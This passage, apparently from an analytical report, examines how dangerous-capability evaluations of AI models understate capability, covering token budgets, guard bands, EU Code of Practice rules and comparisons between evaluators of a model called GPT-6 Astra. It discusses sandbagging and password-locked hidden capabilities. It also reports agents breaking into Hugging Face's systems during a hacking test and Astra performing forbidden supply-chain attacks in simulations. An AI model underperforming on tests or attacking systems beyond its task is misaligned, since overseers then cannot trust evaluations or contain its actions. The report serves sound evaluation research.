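More planted models would narrow the range but wouldn't show that planted capabilities resemble natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they do. A natural capability may stay hidden for reasons much more complicated than a simple password rule. They had also trained their models specifically to do the hidden tasks well, which may have made the ability easier to bring back. And the locked models' outputs were still attempts at the tasks, so some succeeded and could be rewarded. All of these differences would make planted capabilities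 easier to find, so a detection probability measured on them is probably too high for natural ones.

One of their experiments, on very small models, suggests how much this might matter. They compared models locked after normal training with models that had learned the password rule from the start, which is probably more like a natural hidden capability. The researchers eventually unlocked both groups, but the second needed two to four times as many examples.

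Even among models with planted capabilities, a method that works on one set may not work on another. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier studies, including one by Hofstätter and colleagues, in which training a model to stop refusing requests recovered planted capabilities. In their own test, the same kind of training recovered nothing.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checks that could make planted cases more realistic. A model with a planted behaviour should show it reliably, keep its other abilities, and give no obvious signs of tampering in its writing or internal workings. Several of the earlier studies it reviews reported only whether the behaviour appeared. But these checks can't solve a problem Redwood Research points out. Researchers can only confirm that they have recovered performance they already know how to produce, so they can't plant an ability that nobody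 knows how to elicit.

A model might also underperform on purpose without being trained to, because it recognises a test and has some reason to look less capable. Evaluators call this sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think current models probably couldn't hide it reliably without special training, but say they can't give strong assurances. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. If a model held back only on the most dangerous tasks, the detection probability would be lowest on the tasks where evaluators most need it to be high.

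### When the curve goes flat

A low score is more convincing if extra effort had already stopped raising it. McFadyen and colleagues turned this idea into a test. If *y*(*t*) is the score after *t* tokens and *cap* is the largest budget they tried, they calculate

*g* = (*y*(*cap*) − *y*(*cap*/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here *g* is the gain in score over the last doubling of the budget, expressed in percentage points per tenfold increase. AISI counts the curve as having levelled off if *g* is below 1. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, this means the score rose by less than about 0.3 points over the last doubling. On the capture-the-flag challenges, none of the ten models' curves had levelled off at 50 million tokens, so their scores there are lower bounds even in AISI's narrower sense.

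A single success can decide whether a curve counts as flat or rising. With 71 challenges and five attempts at each, one extra success between 25 and 50 million tokens makes *g* about 0.94, so the curve counts as flat. Two make it 1.9, so the curve counts as rising. On FrontierMath's 12 problems, also with five attempts each, one extra success makes *g* about 5.5. A model therefore counts as having levelled off on FrontierMath only if the last doubling of tokens produced no new successes. If the true curve were still rising fast enough to produce one new success on average in that doubling, there would be none about 37% of the time, and the model would wrongly appear to have levelled off.

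Even with plenty of data, a plateau shows only that more tokens wouldn't have helped much under the same protocol. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4 levelled off without feedback on whether its answers were right, but with that feedback it was still improving when it reached the token cap. The HealthBench scores had also levelled off, yet they rose with ten separate attempts.

The rule that ended an attempt when the model repeated itself can also flatten a curve. On HealthBench, this rule ended every attempt without feedback before the model had used its full 10 million tokens, which partly explains the flat part of that curve.

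## Pass/fail thresholds when only a lower bound is known

Suppose a rule requires a steel plate to be at least 10 mm thick, and the surveyor's gauge is accurate to within 0.2 mm. A plate that reads 10.1 mm may be thick enough or slightly too thin. A cautious surveyor accepts only readings of 10.2 mm or more, and can work out how often a bad plate will still get through. Rules for AI models also compare a score with a limit, but nobody can say how far the score may be from the model's actual capability.

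### Accepting a plate

The surveyor's method comes from a JCGM guide that the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) republished as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). In the guide's terms, the true thickness must reach the tolerance limit of 10 mm, and the reading must reach the acceptance limit of 10.2 mm. The 0.2 mm between them is a guard band.

If "good to 0.2 mm" means two standard deviations, a common convention, and errors follow the normal curve, a plate that reads exactly 10.2 mm has a 2.3% chance of being too thin. Without a guard band, the surveyor would also accept a plate that reads exactly 10 mm, which has a 50% chance of being too thin.

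The guard band causes the surveyor to reject some of the owner's sound plates. A plate that is really 10.1 mm thick is sound, but the gauge will show less than the 10.2 mm acceptance limit about 84% of the time. Widening the guard band lets fewer bad plates through but rejects more good ones. Only a better gauge reduces both kinds of mistake. With a gauge good to 0.05 mm, the surveyor could lower the limit to 10.05 mm and would reject that same plate only 2.3% of the time.

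A guard band can also be placed to give the person under inspection the benefit of the doubt. In one of the guide's examples, police measure speeds with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only when the radar reads about 107 km/h or more.

The guide assumes that whoever took the measurement has already corrected for every significant systematic error they recognise. If a gauge reads 0.5 mm too thick and nobody has noticed, a 9.8 mm plate will usually pass, even with a guard band. The elicitation gap is this kind of error, and evaluators have no certified standard to measure it against.

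### The same rule applied to a model

A rule might require safeguards for any model able to complete 20% of a set of hacking tasks. A model that scores 30% must have safeguards, provided the evaluator has excluded luck and cheating. If a model scores 5%, with five successes in 100 independent attempts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 10%. But that bound holds only for the protocol used, and the model might be able to reach 20% under a different one.

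AISI illustrates the difficulty with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of the budget. With *t* in millions of tokens, the score in percent is

*s*(*t*) = 5 + 25 × log(*t*/2) / log(25)

Each doubling of the budget adds about 5.4 points. The score reaches 20% when *t* = 2 × 25^0.6, or about 14 million tokens. Two evaluators can measure the same weights correctly, yet one who allows 10 million tokens gets 17.5% and passes the model, while one who allows 20 million gets 23% and fails it.

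The 20% threshold is invented, and AISI's two figures are illustrative, not measurements of a particular model. The straight line between them is also an assumption, although AISI found roughly this pattern in its hacking tests. It can't hold for budgets under about 1 million tokens, where it would give a score below zero. The calculation also keeps the scaffold fixed and ignores chance variation. With 100 attempts, the standard error near the threshold is about 4 percentage points, so a model tested with a budget anywhere from about 8 to 23 million tokens could easily pass or fail.

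Specifying a token budget in the rule would stop the verdict from flipping. If the budget were 50 million tokens, this model would fail, and the dispute would be over whether 50 million is the right number. If it were 2 million, regulators would need a margin for any capability that tests at that budget miss. Allowing for the full 25-point gain would put the acceptance limit at −5%, which no model could meet.

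Three imaginary models show how different rules cope. C follows AISI's illustration, and the other figures are invented.

| Model | Score at 2 million tokens | Score at 50 million tokens | Best an attacker could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| B | 5% | 17% | 25% |
| C | 5% | 30% | 40% |

With the threshold at 20%, a perfect rule would pass A and fail B and C. Failing A would be a false alarm, and passing B or C would be a missed danger.

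### A fixed margin below the threshold

The simplest fix is to set the acceptance limit some distance below the threshold, as the surveyor does. This can't work for the three models at 2 million tokens, because they all score 5%. A limit above 5% passes all three, including the two dangerous ones, while a limit of 5% or lower fails all three, including the harmless one.

A margin is more useful at 50 million tokens, where model B would pass without one, with a score of 17%. A 5-point margin lowers the limit from 20% to 15%, and all three models are then classified correctly. A model that scored 14% in the test would still pass, even if an attacker could get it to score 25%.

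Barnett and Thiergart describe margins, or "safety buffers", in the first versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which were meant to cover growth in capabilities between tests. The developer would test for precursor abilities, which should appear well before the dangerous ones, and could keep scaling up its models while the precursors were absent. The buffer fails if the dangerous ability appears before the next scheduled test or together with its precursor. Barnett and Thiergart add that better elicitation could raise both at once, so a new scaffold could use up the whole buffer without any further training.

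The European Union's current rules for the most capable models also involve a margin. Companies can follow the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories must divide each major risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities, and add a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must account for under-elicitation, among other things, but the Code gives no figure or formula for it.

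The best way to choose a margin between a model's measured score and the threshold is probably to look at how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Evaluators could record how far each older model's results rose in the year after its release, then set a margin that would have covered 95% of those rises. They would need a separate margin for each kind of task, since a larger budget helps far more on some benchmarks than on others. They would also need to update the record often. On hacking tasks, newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones did, so a margin based on last year's models would tend to be too small.

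### "Cannot rule out"

Another kind of rule requires the developer to apply safeguards unless it can rule out that the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic reasoned this way in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. It hadn't established that the model could substantially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

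OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) explains that the company did the same with Astra after expert assessments and only a few days of internal tests. Although OpenAI was still benchmarking the model, it paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and automatically monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

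OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring took about 20% as much computing as the work it covered. Eleven days after the announcement, a significant number of workloads were still on hold. The rule explains only part of this, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after that incident.

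OpenAI had much stronger evidence by 1 September, when it confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model without the extra controls.

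So this alarm was correct, but one case is little evidence of how often such alarms are false. That rate will be hard to measure, because showing that an alarm was false means establishing that the model lacks the capability, which the evaluators couldn't do. A missed danger is easier to recognise, because someone may eventually get the model to show the capability.

One objection is that the rule, read literally, would fail every model, weak or strong. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests can't establish upper bounds on capability, then nobody can ever rule out a capability.

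OpenAI doesn't read it literally. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, so it must have thought the evidence good enough in that case. "Ruling out" then means making the probability low enough, and a rule could say how low. Suppose regulators will accept a 5% chance that the model has the capability after a search has failed to find it. The formula for failed searches gives the detection probability that the search needs:

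| Chance of the capability before the search | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.4% |

A mediocre search is enough to clear a model that probably lacks the capability, but the search has to be almost perfect if the model is very good at everything related. To demonstrate a detection probability of 99.4%, evaluators would have to recover about 500 planted capabilities in a row, and existing studies have used a handful. The probability that the model had the capability before testing is also a matter of judgement, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether the same test result clears it.

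The objection is therefore right about models close to the threshold, since in practice nearly all of them would fail, including A if evaluators had good reason to suspect it. How much this matters depends on what happens to a model that fails. Astra was delayed by weeks and given a restricted release, with automatic checks that OpenAI warned would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work. A company of OpenAI's size can bear such delays and restrictions. If failing meant a ban, the same rule would ban strong models in general, and a legislature that wanted this should say so openly instead of leaving it to a testing rule.

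The "cannot rule out" rule has one clear advantage over a plain threshold, which is that it gives developers a reason to search hard. A developer that tests its model badly gets a low score and passes a plain threshold, but under this rule a bad test should not count as evidence. This works only if the person judging the search is willing to reject a weak one. Developers who judge their own searches can decide that they have looked hard enough.

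### Rules that prescribe the elicitation

Regulators can also specify how hard the evaluator must try. The Code of Practice requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of missing capabilities or being deceived by the model. It mentions adjusting the inference budget, scaffold and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. The developer must at least match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, and the scaffolds and tools that ordinary users are likely to have.

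The Code also says that evaluation teams should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing for long runs and reruns, and engineers to find bugs or refusals that would artificially lower the score. For most risks, it considers at least 20 business days appropriate for an evaluation. The developer must then describe its elicitation to the EU's AI Office and supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

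This is more demanding than a threshold alone, but the requirements contain few numbers. The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, beyond what providers generally accept as best practice, but does not specify how many tokens that implies. It is much more exact about attackers who might steal model weights. Developers must plan for outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A similar description of the people who might misuse a model would determine most of *b* in *C*(*M*, *b*), and a regulator could then check whether the test matched it.

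For the token budget, AISI suggests plotting the cost per success at different limits. On hard tasks the cost starts high, because short attempts rarely succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget at the lowest point is a sensible guess at what a thrifty attacker would spend. A government determined to break into a particular network would pay far more, so a rule meant to guard against governments should set a higher limit.

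Prescribed elicitation produces fewer false alarms than "cannot rule out", because a developer can pass by doing the required work and getting a low score. At 50 million tokens, the rule correctly passes A and fails C. It misses B unless it also includes a safety margin, because B's attackers have a method that the evaluators didn't use. The Code's combination of elicitation standards and a safety margin is therefore sensible, despite the missing figures.

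One of the Code's exemptions is weaker. It lets a developer skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Two models can score the same on a lightweight benchmark but differ when given a large budget, as A and C do. The Code partly guards against this by also requiring that the developer know of no other difference likely to materially increase the risk, and by calling for a wide safety margin when the comparison is uncertain. But a developer that has run only lightweight tests is unlikely to know of such a difference.

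### What the EU can enforce

The Code is voluntary, but it helps companies follow the EU's AI Act, which is law. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Office can demand documents, get access to a model for its own evaluations and require corrective measures. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

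Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most capable models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. The same newsletter describes an open letter in which three policy groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including evaluation results.

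That would take staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the three groups. Pour Demain found the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Developers make most of the choices that determine a verdict. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that existing requirements leave them considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers also decide when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose this as a decision. In the hacking example, stopping at 10 million tokens instead of 20 million turned a fail into a pass. An inspector who saw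 only the score of 17.5% could not tell that the result depended on when testing stopped.

Some evidence suggests that companies adjust their budgets. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares company practice with the Code, records flexible token limits in hacking tests and five attempts per question in weapons-related ones. Charnock and colleagues expect that giving outside evaluators more access and time would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. They suggest that full white-box access may suit cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

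### Why a pass expires

A pass can go out of date even though a model's weights don't change in storage the way a ship's steel corrodes between surveys. The threshold concerns what people can do with the model, and that also depends on things outside the weights.

Cheaper tokens are the easiest case to calculate. Suppose attackers can afford 5 million tokens per attempt. On AISI's illustrative curve, the model would score about 12%, and a regulator who had specified the attackers' budget correctly would pass it. If the price of tokens then halved every year, the same money would buy 14 million tokens after about a year and a half, and the model would score 20% without any change to its weights or new ways of using it.

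A better scaffold can have the same effect much faster. Any pass based on GPT-4 Turbo's first buffer-overflow score would have become invalid the day Project Naptime gave the model a new scaffold. Similarly, a model that couldn't search for software flaws efficiently may be able to once someone publishes a good tool for it to call.

A failing result lasts longer than a passing one, because once somebody has found a way to get a model over the threshold, the method remains available. The danger may shrink if defenders fix the flaws the model exploits, but then the threshold is out of date and the rule-maker should change it.

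### What should trigger a new test

The Code of Practice requires developers to update their risk report if they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Its fairly complete list of examples includes further training, new tools, a larger inference budget, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and a material improvement in evaluation methods. If a developer's own change to a model triggers the update, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable" time to finish.

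For its most capable models, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools and computing power) haven't changed since the last report. This exemption is risky because a developer who assumes that a model's capabilities are fixed by its weights will conclude that nothing has changed, and often the only way to check is to repeat the test with current methods. The AI Office could fix this by accepting the exemption only after a short retest.

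A fixed date for retesting is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change. Incidents alone make poor triggers because the model may already have done harm by then. More specific triggers could come from the test result. The Code already requires developers to list the foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would fail. For the model that passed with 5 million tokens, one such condition would be attackers being able to afford 14 million. The regulator could require a new test when the price of tokens has halved, which would leave some time before the model crosses the threshold.

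New scaffolds need a different check, because nobody can predict their effect from a price. An evaluator could keep a small set of tasks and run older models on them whenever a promising scaffold appears. If a score rises by more than, say, half the distance to the threshold, the evaluator would run the full evaluation. This requires continued access to models that their developers have replaced. Charnock and colleagues also recommend such access, so that outsiders can repeat earlier tests.

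None of these triggers helps once a developer has published the weights, for the reason Redwood Research gave. The original test would then need a margin large enough to cover years of better scaffolds, new tools and falling prices, and nobody knows how large that margin should be.

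## Comparing results from different evaluators

Two evaluators can report different scores for the same model because one made a mistake, because of chance, or because they tested it under different conditions. Laboratories that measure physical objects have a routine way to tell these explanations apart, which requires them to measure the same object and state their margins of error, but evaluators of AI models often do neither.

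### Sending one object to several laboratories

In standard measurement terms, repeatability is how closely results agree when the same people measure the same object with the same procedure and equipment over a short period. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the people, equipment or place change. A surveyor can test repeatability by measuring a steel plate ten times at the same spot. To test reproducibility, the surveyor needs a colleague to measure that spot with a different instrument.

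Laboratories do this by sending a stable object from one to the next, or by dividing a uniform batch of material among them. Each reports a value *x* and an uncertainty *U*, usually two standard deviations. For any two laboratories, the organiser can calculate

*E* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

If *E* is above 1, the laboratories disagree by more than their stated errors explain. For example, if one measures a plate as 10.00 mm thick and another as 10.08 mm, each with a stated error of ±0.05 mm, *E* is about 1.1. At least one of them has probably underestimated its error.

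AI models should suit this method well. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them exactly, so every evaluator could test an identical model at the same time. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a joint pilot of this kind for the international network of government AI institutes. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with published weights, on general knowledge, made-up facts and performance in several languages. The network's July 2025 exercise tested agents on tasks that included hacking, and focused on testing methods rather than the models' capabilities.

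Comparisons are much messier for the strongest closed models, because their developers don't share the weights. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. In April 2025 Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%. OpenAI's figure came from a set of 180 problems and Epoch's from a later set of 290. If both sets were random samples of similar problems, *E* would be about 2, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

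Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power, and that the different problem sets might have affected the scores. The released o3 was also a different version from the one OpenAI had announced, tuned for speed and everyday use. With so many differences at once, nobody could say how much each contributed, and both scores could be correct.

### What has to match

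Two evaluators who use the same tasks can compare their results only if they also use the same checkpoint, safeguards, access, scaffold, budget, number of attempts, feedback and scoring. The experiments described earlier show that changing the scaffold, budget or feedback can move a score by more than ten percentage points. Differences in the other conditions can matter as much.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training, and developers may give several checkpoints the same name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one completed it in 3 of 10. That difference alone could be luck, since two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer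 checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Safeguards change a score by making the model refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on TroubleshootingBench, which asks the model to find errors in laboratory procedures. Astra scored 48%, or 63% after an adjustment for refusals, and another evaluator could publish either number in good faith.

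The number of attempts has a similar effect. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten long hacking scenarios (90%) in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, but its average success rate was 59%. A reader who compared the 90% from one report with the 59% from another would wrongly see a large disagreement.

Benchmarks can score the same successful attack differently. In one ExploitBench task, Astra couldn't exploit the known flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one and used that to run its own code. OpenAI cites this as an example of how contamination may have inflated Astra's score. On ExploitGym, another benchmark, the same attack would have scored zero, because a judge checks that the model used the intended flaw.

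One evaluator's results can also stop being comparable over time. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI changed its ExploitBench scoring and test infrastructure, and the changes slightly raised scores. It also replaced the grader on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws, after deciding that the public one often couldn't trace a flaw to its cause. Both changes may well be improvements, but differences between old and new scores partly reflect the changes in testing and grading.

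### GPT-6 Astra under three evaluators

The table compares three sets of tests on GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities: Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, AISI's Zero Energy range and the tests that OpenAI's own experts supervised.

| | Irregular | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Real software and hardware | Simulated company network | A browser and an operating system |
| What the model started with | A security objective | Extra internal access, but no login credentials | Source code, working builds and research tools |
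| Internet | No | No | Yes |
| Time taken | Not stated | Median of 42.6 hours | 41 hours for the browser, up to 12 for the operating system |
| Result | 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium, 39% of hard, none of the elite | Success in all 11 completed runs | Success against both targets |

These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ. Even OpenAI's own benchmarks produced very different scores. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench. With four attempts at each challenge, it solved 99.2% of those on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. It succeeded against 10 of 22 targets on Sandbox Bench, which involves breaking out of restricted software environments. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, gives 42.4% for ExploitGym and 39.0% for the version of ExploitBench that OpenAI rebuilt with recent flaws.

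In Irregular's tests, Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, and the predictions apparently didn't fit this model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same at each difficulty level, at 14%, 15% and 17%. Astra's 39% success rate on hard challenges is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on another evaluator's hard challenges.

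The most puzzling difference is on hardened targets, which have strong defences. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into two hardened ones. Differences in method could explain this. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents (extra copies of a model that work on parts of a task). In its article, Irregular doesn't give its scaffold, token budget or number of attempts, or say whether safeguards were active. The targets may also have differed in difficulty.

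A headline could describe three of Astra's browser attacks in the same words, even though the browsers had different protections. Irregular's test switched off the browser's content sandbox, which normally contains an attack, so the flaw Astra found would not have been enough to take over an ordinary browser. In OpenAI's test, Astra escaped the sandbox after 29 hours, but experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.

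AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says Zero Energy is meant to test whether models can find and exploit a route into a professionally designed network with no planted weakness. But a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI considers them to have started from "assumed compromise", as though an attacker already had a foothold. The next version of the range will separately test starting from outside the network and starting from inside it.

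The results are therefore a lower bound on what Astra can do from inside such a network, but not on what it can do from outside. They also do not show whether it could evade a security team, because nobody was watching and responding. Thesis9 adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the model fewer ways in but also less to search through.

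Some conclusions are still safe. Both Irregular and OpenAI saw Astra find unknown flaws in real software and turn them into attacks. Astra can also take over a well-defended network without human help, starting from inside it. If OpenAI's checks were sound, its successes against hardened targets also stand, regardless of what Irregular failed to find.

These figures don't show that AISI elicits models better than Irregular does, or that the zero Irregular recorded on elite challenges is the best Astra can do. They also can't yet be compared with results for rival developers' models, because AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models.

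Evaluators could learn more by sharing tasks. Suppose AISI and Irregular each tested the same checkpoint on the same 20 challenges, with five attempts at each. In the first round, both would follow the same written protocol. If the true success rate was about 40% and the attempts were independent, their scores should rarely differ by more than 14 percentage points by chance, so a larger gap would suggest an error or an unrecorded difference. In the second round, each would use its own best methods. Any additional gap would be an estimate of how much the two differ in elicitation.

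### Keeping tests comparable or trying everything

The two rounds would need different protocols because full elicitation makes results harder to compare. An evaluator comparing models wants to test them all the same way, but to find out how dangerous one model is, the evaluator wants to use whatever works best on it, including methods that didn't exist when earlier models were tested.

AISI keeps its time horizons comparable by giving each model only 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold, though it acknowledges that both choices understate what the model can do. To estimate an 80% time horizon, an evaluator fits a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths, then finds the length at which the curve drops to 80%. If the model solves nearly every task, the curve never drops that far. Without the token cap, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate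 a horizon.

The token cap is already starting to fail for this purpose. The longest task in the suite would take a human expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under the cap, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed it. AISI can estimate horizons for these models, but the upper margins are very wide. Longer tasks would be a better remedy than tighter caps, but they are expensive to calibrate, and AISI has only a few timed human attempts at its six longest tasks.

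A time horizon at 2.5 million tokens is a sound way to compare models tested by the same procedure, but a poor measure of how long an attack a criminal could run. In its example wording, AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in its suite. People who quote the 16-minute figure tend to leave out the token budget and the condition that the tasks be similar to AISI's.

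Using the same protocol for every model doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because a scaffold may suit one model better than another. But if evaluators tune the scaffold for each model, some of the difference in results could come from unequal effort by the engineers. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time horizon study and put less work into the rest.

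Evaluators can largely avoid choosing between a low budget and a high one, because one long run also gives a result for every smaller budget. They can compare the low-budget score with older models' scores and use the high-budget score to judge danger. AISI now tests the strongest models at several budgets. It is also working on "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets beyond which a larger budget doesn't let a model solve harder tasks, and on ways to predict high-budget results from low-budget runs. With scaffolds, evaluators have to run both the old and the new one, because a result from the new scaffold doesn't show what the old one would have produced.

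### Whether rankings survive when scores do not

Differences between evaluators' scores would matter less if every evaluator ranked models in the same order. The best evidence for consistent rankings comes from Ndzomga (2026), who compared 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. According to Starace's summary, changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict, but the rank order stayed stable.

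That stability is probably due in large part to the number of models. Seventy models form 2,415 pairs, and in most of those pairs one model is much better than the other. If a new scaffold reversed the order of the top five, only 10 pairs would change, or 0.4%. The overall ranking would look almost perfectly stable, but someone who wanted to know which model was most capable would get the wrong answer.

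Rankings are less stable when models score close together. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites research by Hochlehnert and colleagues on mathematical reasoning, in which the order of the leading models could change with the token-sampling settings, random seed, prompt format and even hardware.

Larger token budgets tend to widen the gaps between models without changing their order, because newer models are usually ahead already and gain more from the extra tokens. In an example from AISI, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. The best models went from roughly 2 hours to 14 over the same range, so their lead grew from about 80 minutes to 10 hours. A ranking at the small budget would put the models in the right order but make the weaker one look like a much closer substitute for the best.

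AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Two evaluators who choose different tasks could therefore rank two models of similar capability in opposite orders.

Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol by enough that the choice of evaluator hardly matters. Astra solved more than twice as many of Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges as Sol, and 10 of OpenAI's Sandbox Bench targets compared with Sol's one. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, although Thesis9 reports AISI's caveat that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped it. The only near-tie was in Irregular's short tests of evading detection, where Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%.

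Rankings of behaviour are less reliable, and OpenAI and AISI ranked the same two models in opposite orders. OpenAI set traps to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned hacking task. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests that imitated the benchmark, and Astra never did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than Sol in tests where another language model simulated the surrounding computer systems. These tests measure propensity, which depends heavily on how the model interprets its situation, so neither ranking will necessarily hold elsewhere.

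A stable ranking has limited value for a rule with a threshold. If one evaluator's scores are all 20 percentage points too low, it will rank the models correctly, but some dangerous models could still pass.

### Tokens, money and time

When success rates don't distinguish two models, evaluators can still compare the time and money each success takes. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. At 95% confidence, these results show only that their success rates are above about 78% and 76%, which isn't enough to tell the models apart. But Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The much-quoted run that took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 was GPT-6.2 Astra's best, so a fair comparison should use the medians.

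Money is the most natural scale for judging attackers because their budgets are in dollars rather than tokens. But token prices are commercial decisions and can change quickly. OpenAI reports that Irregular estimated Astra's successes cost about a third as much as Sol's, assuming that both models' tokens had the same price. If Astra's tokens cost three times as much as Sol's, the two models' successes would cost about the same.

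Tokens don't depend on price, but they aren't a fixed unit. Models from different developers divide text into tokens differently, and a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model. Scaffolds may also count tokens differently, for example by including or leaving out text the model has already processed.

Elapsed time is the easiest scale to misread, because it measures effort only when combined with the number of agents working. Astra took 41 hours to break the official browser in OpenAI's test and a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy. With 64 subagents running throughout, 41 hours could contain more than 2,600 hours of agents' work. Elapsed time is still useful to a defender who wants to know how quickly an attack could unfold.

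Evaluators would do best to publish token counts by type, along with the number of agents and the token prices on the day of the test. Readers could then work out the cost at later prices, which they can't do from a dollar figure alone.

The time a task takes a person is another common scale, because it applies to tasks from different fields. AISI estimated in February 2026 that time horizons on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. To compare this with METR's software results, AISI recalculated METR's trend for 80% reliability over roughly the same period and got a doubling time of 4.2 months. It is encouraging that different tasks gave similar rates, but the agreement partly depends on AISI's token cap, since its trend over the past year is steeper at 50 million tokens.

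The human times are uncertain because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Different experts might also have been faster or slower.

### What publications leave out

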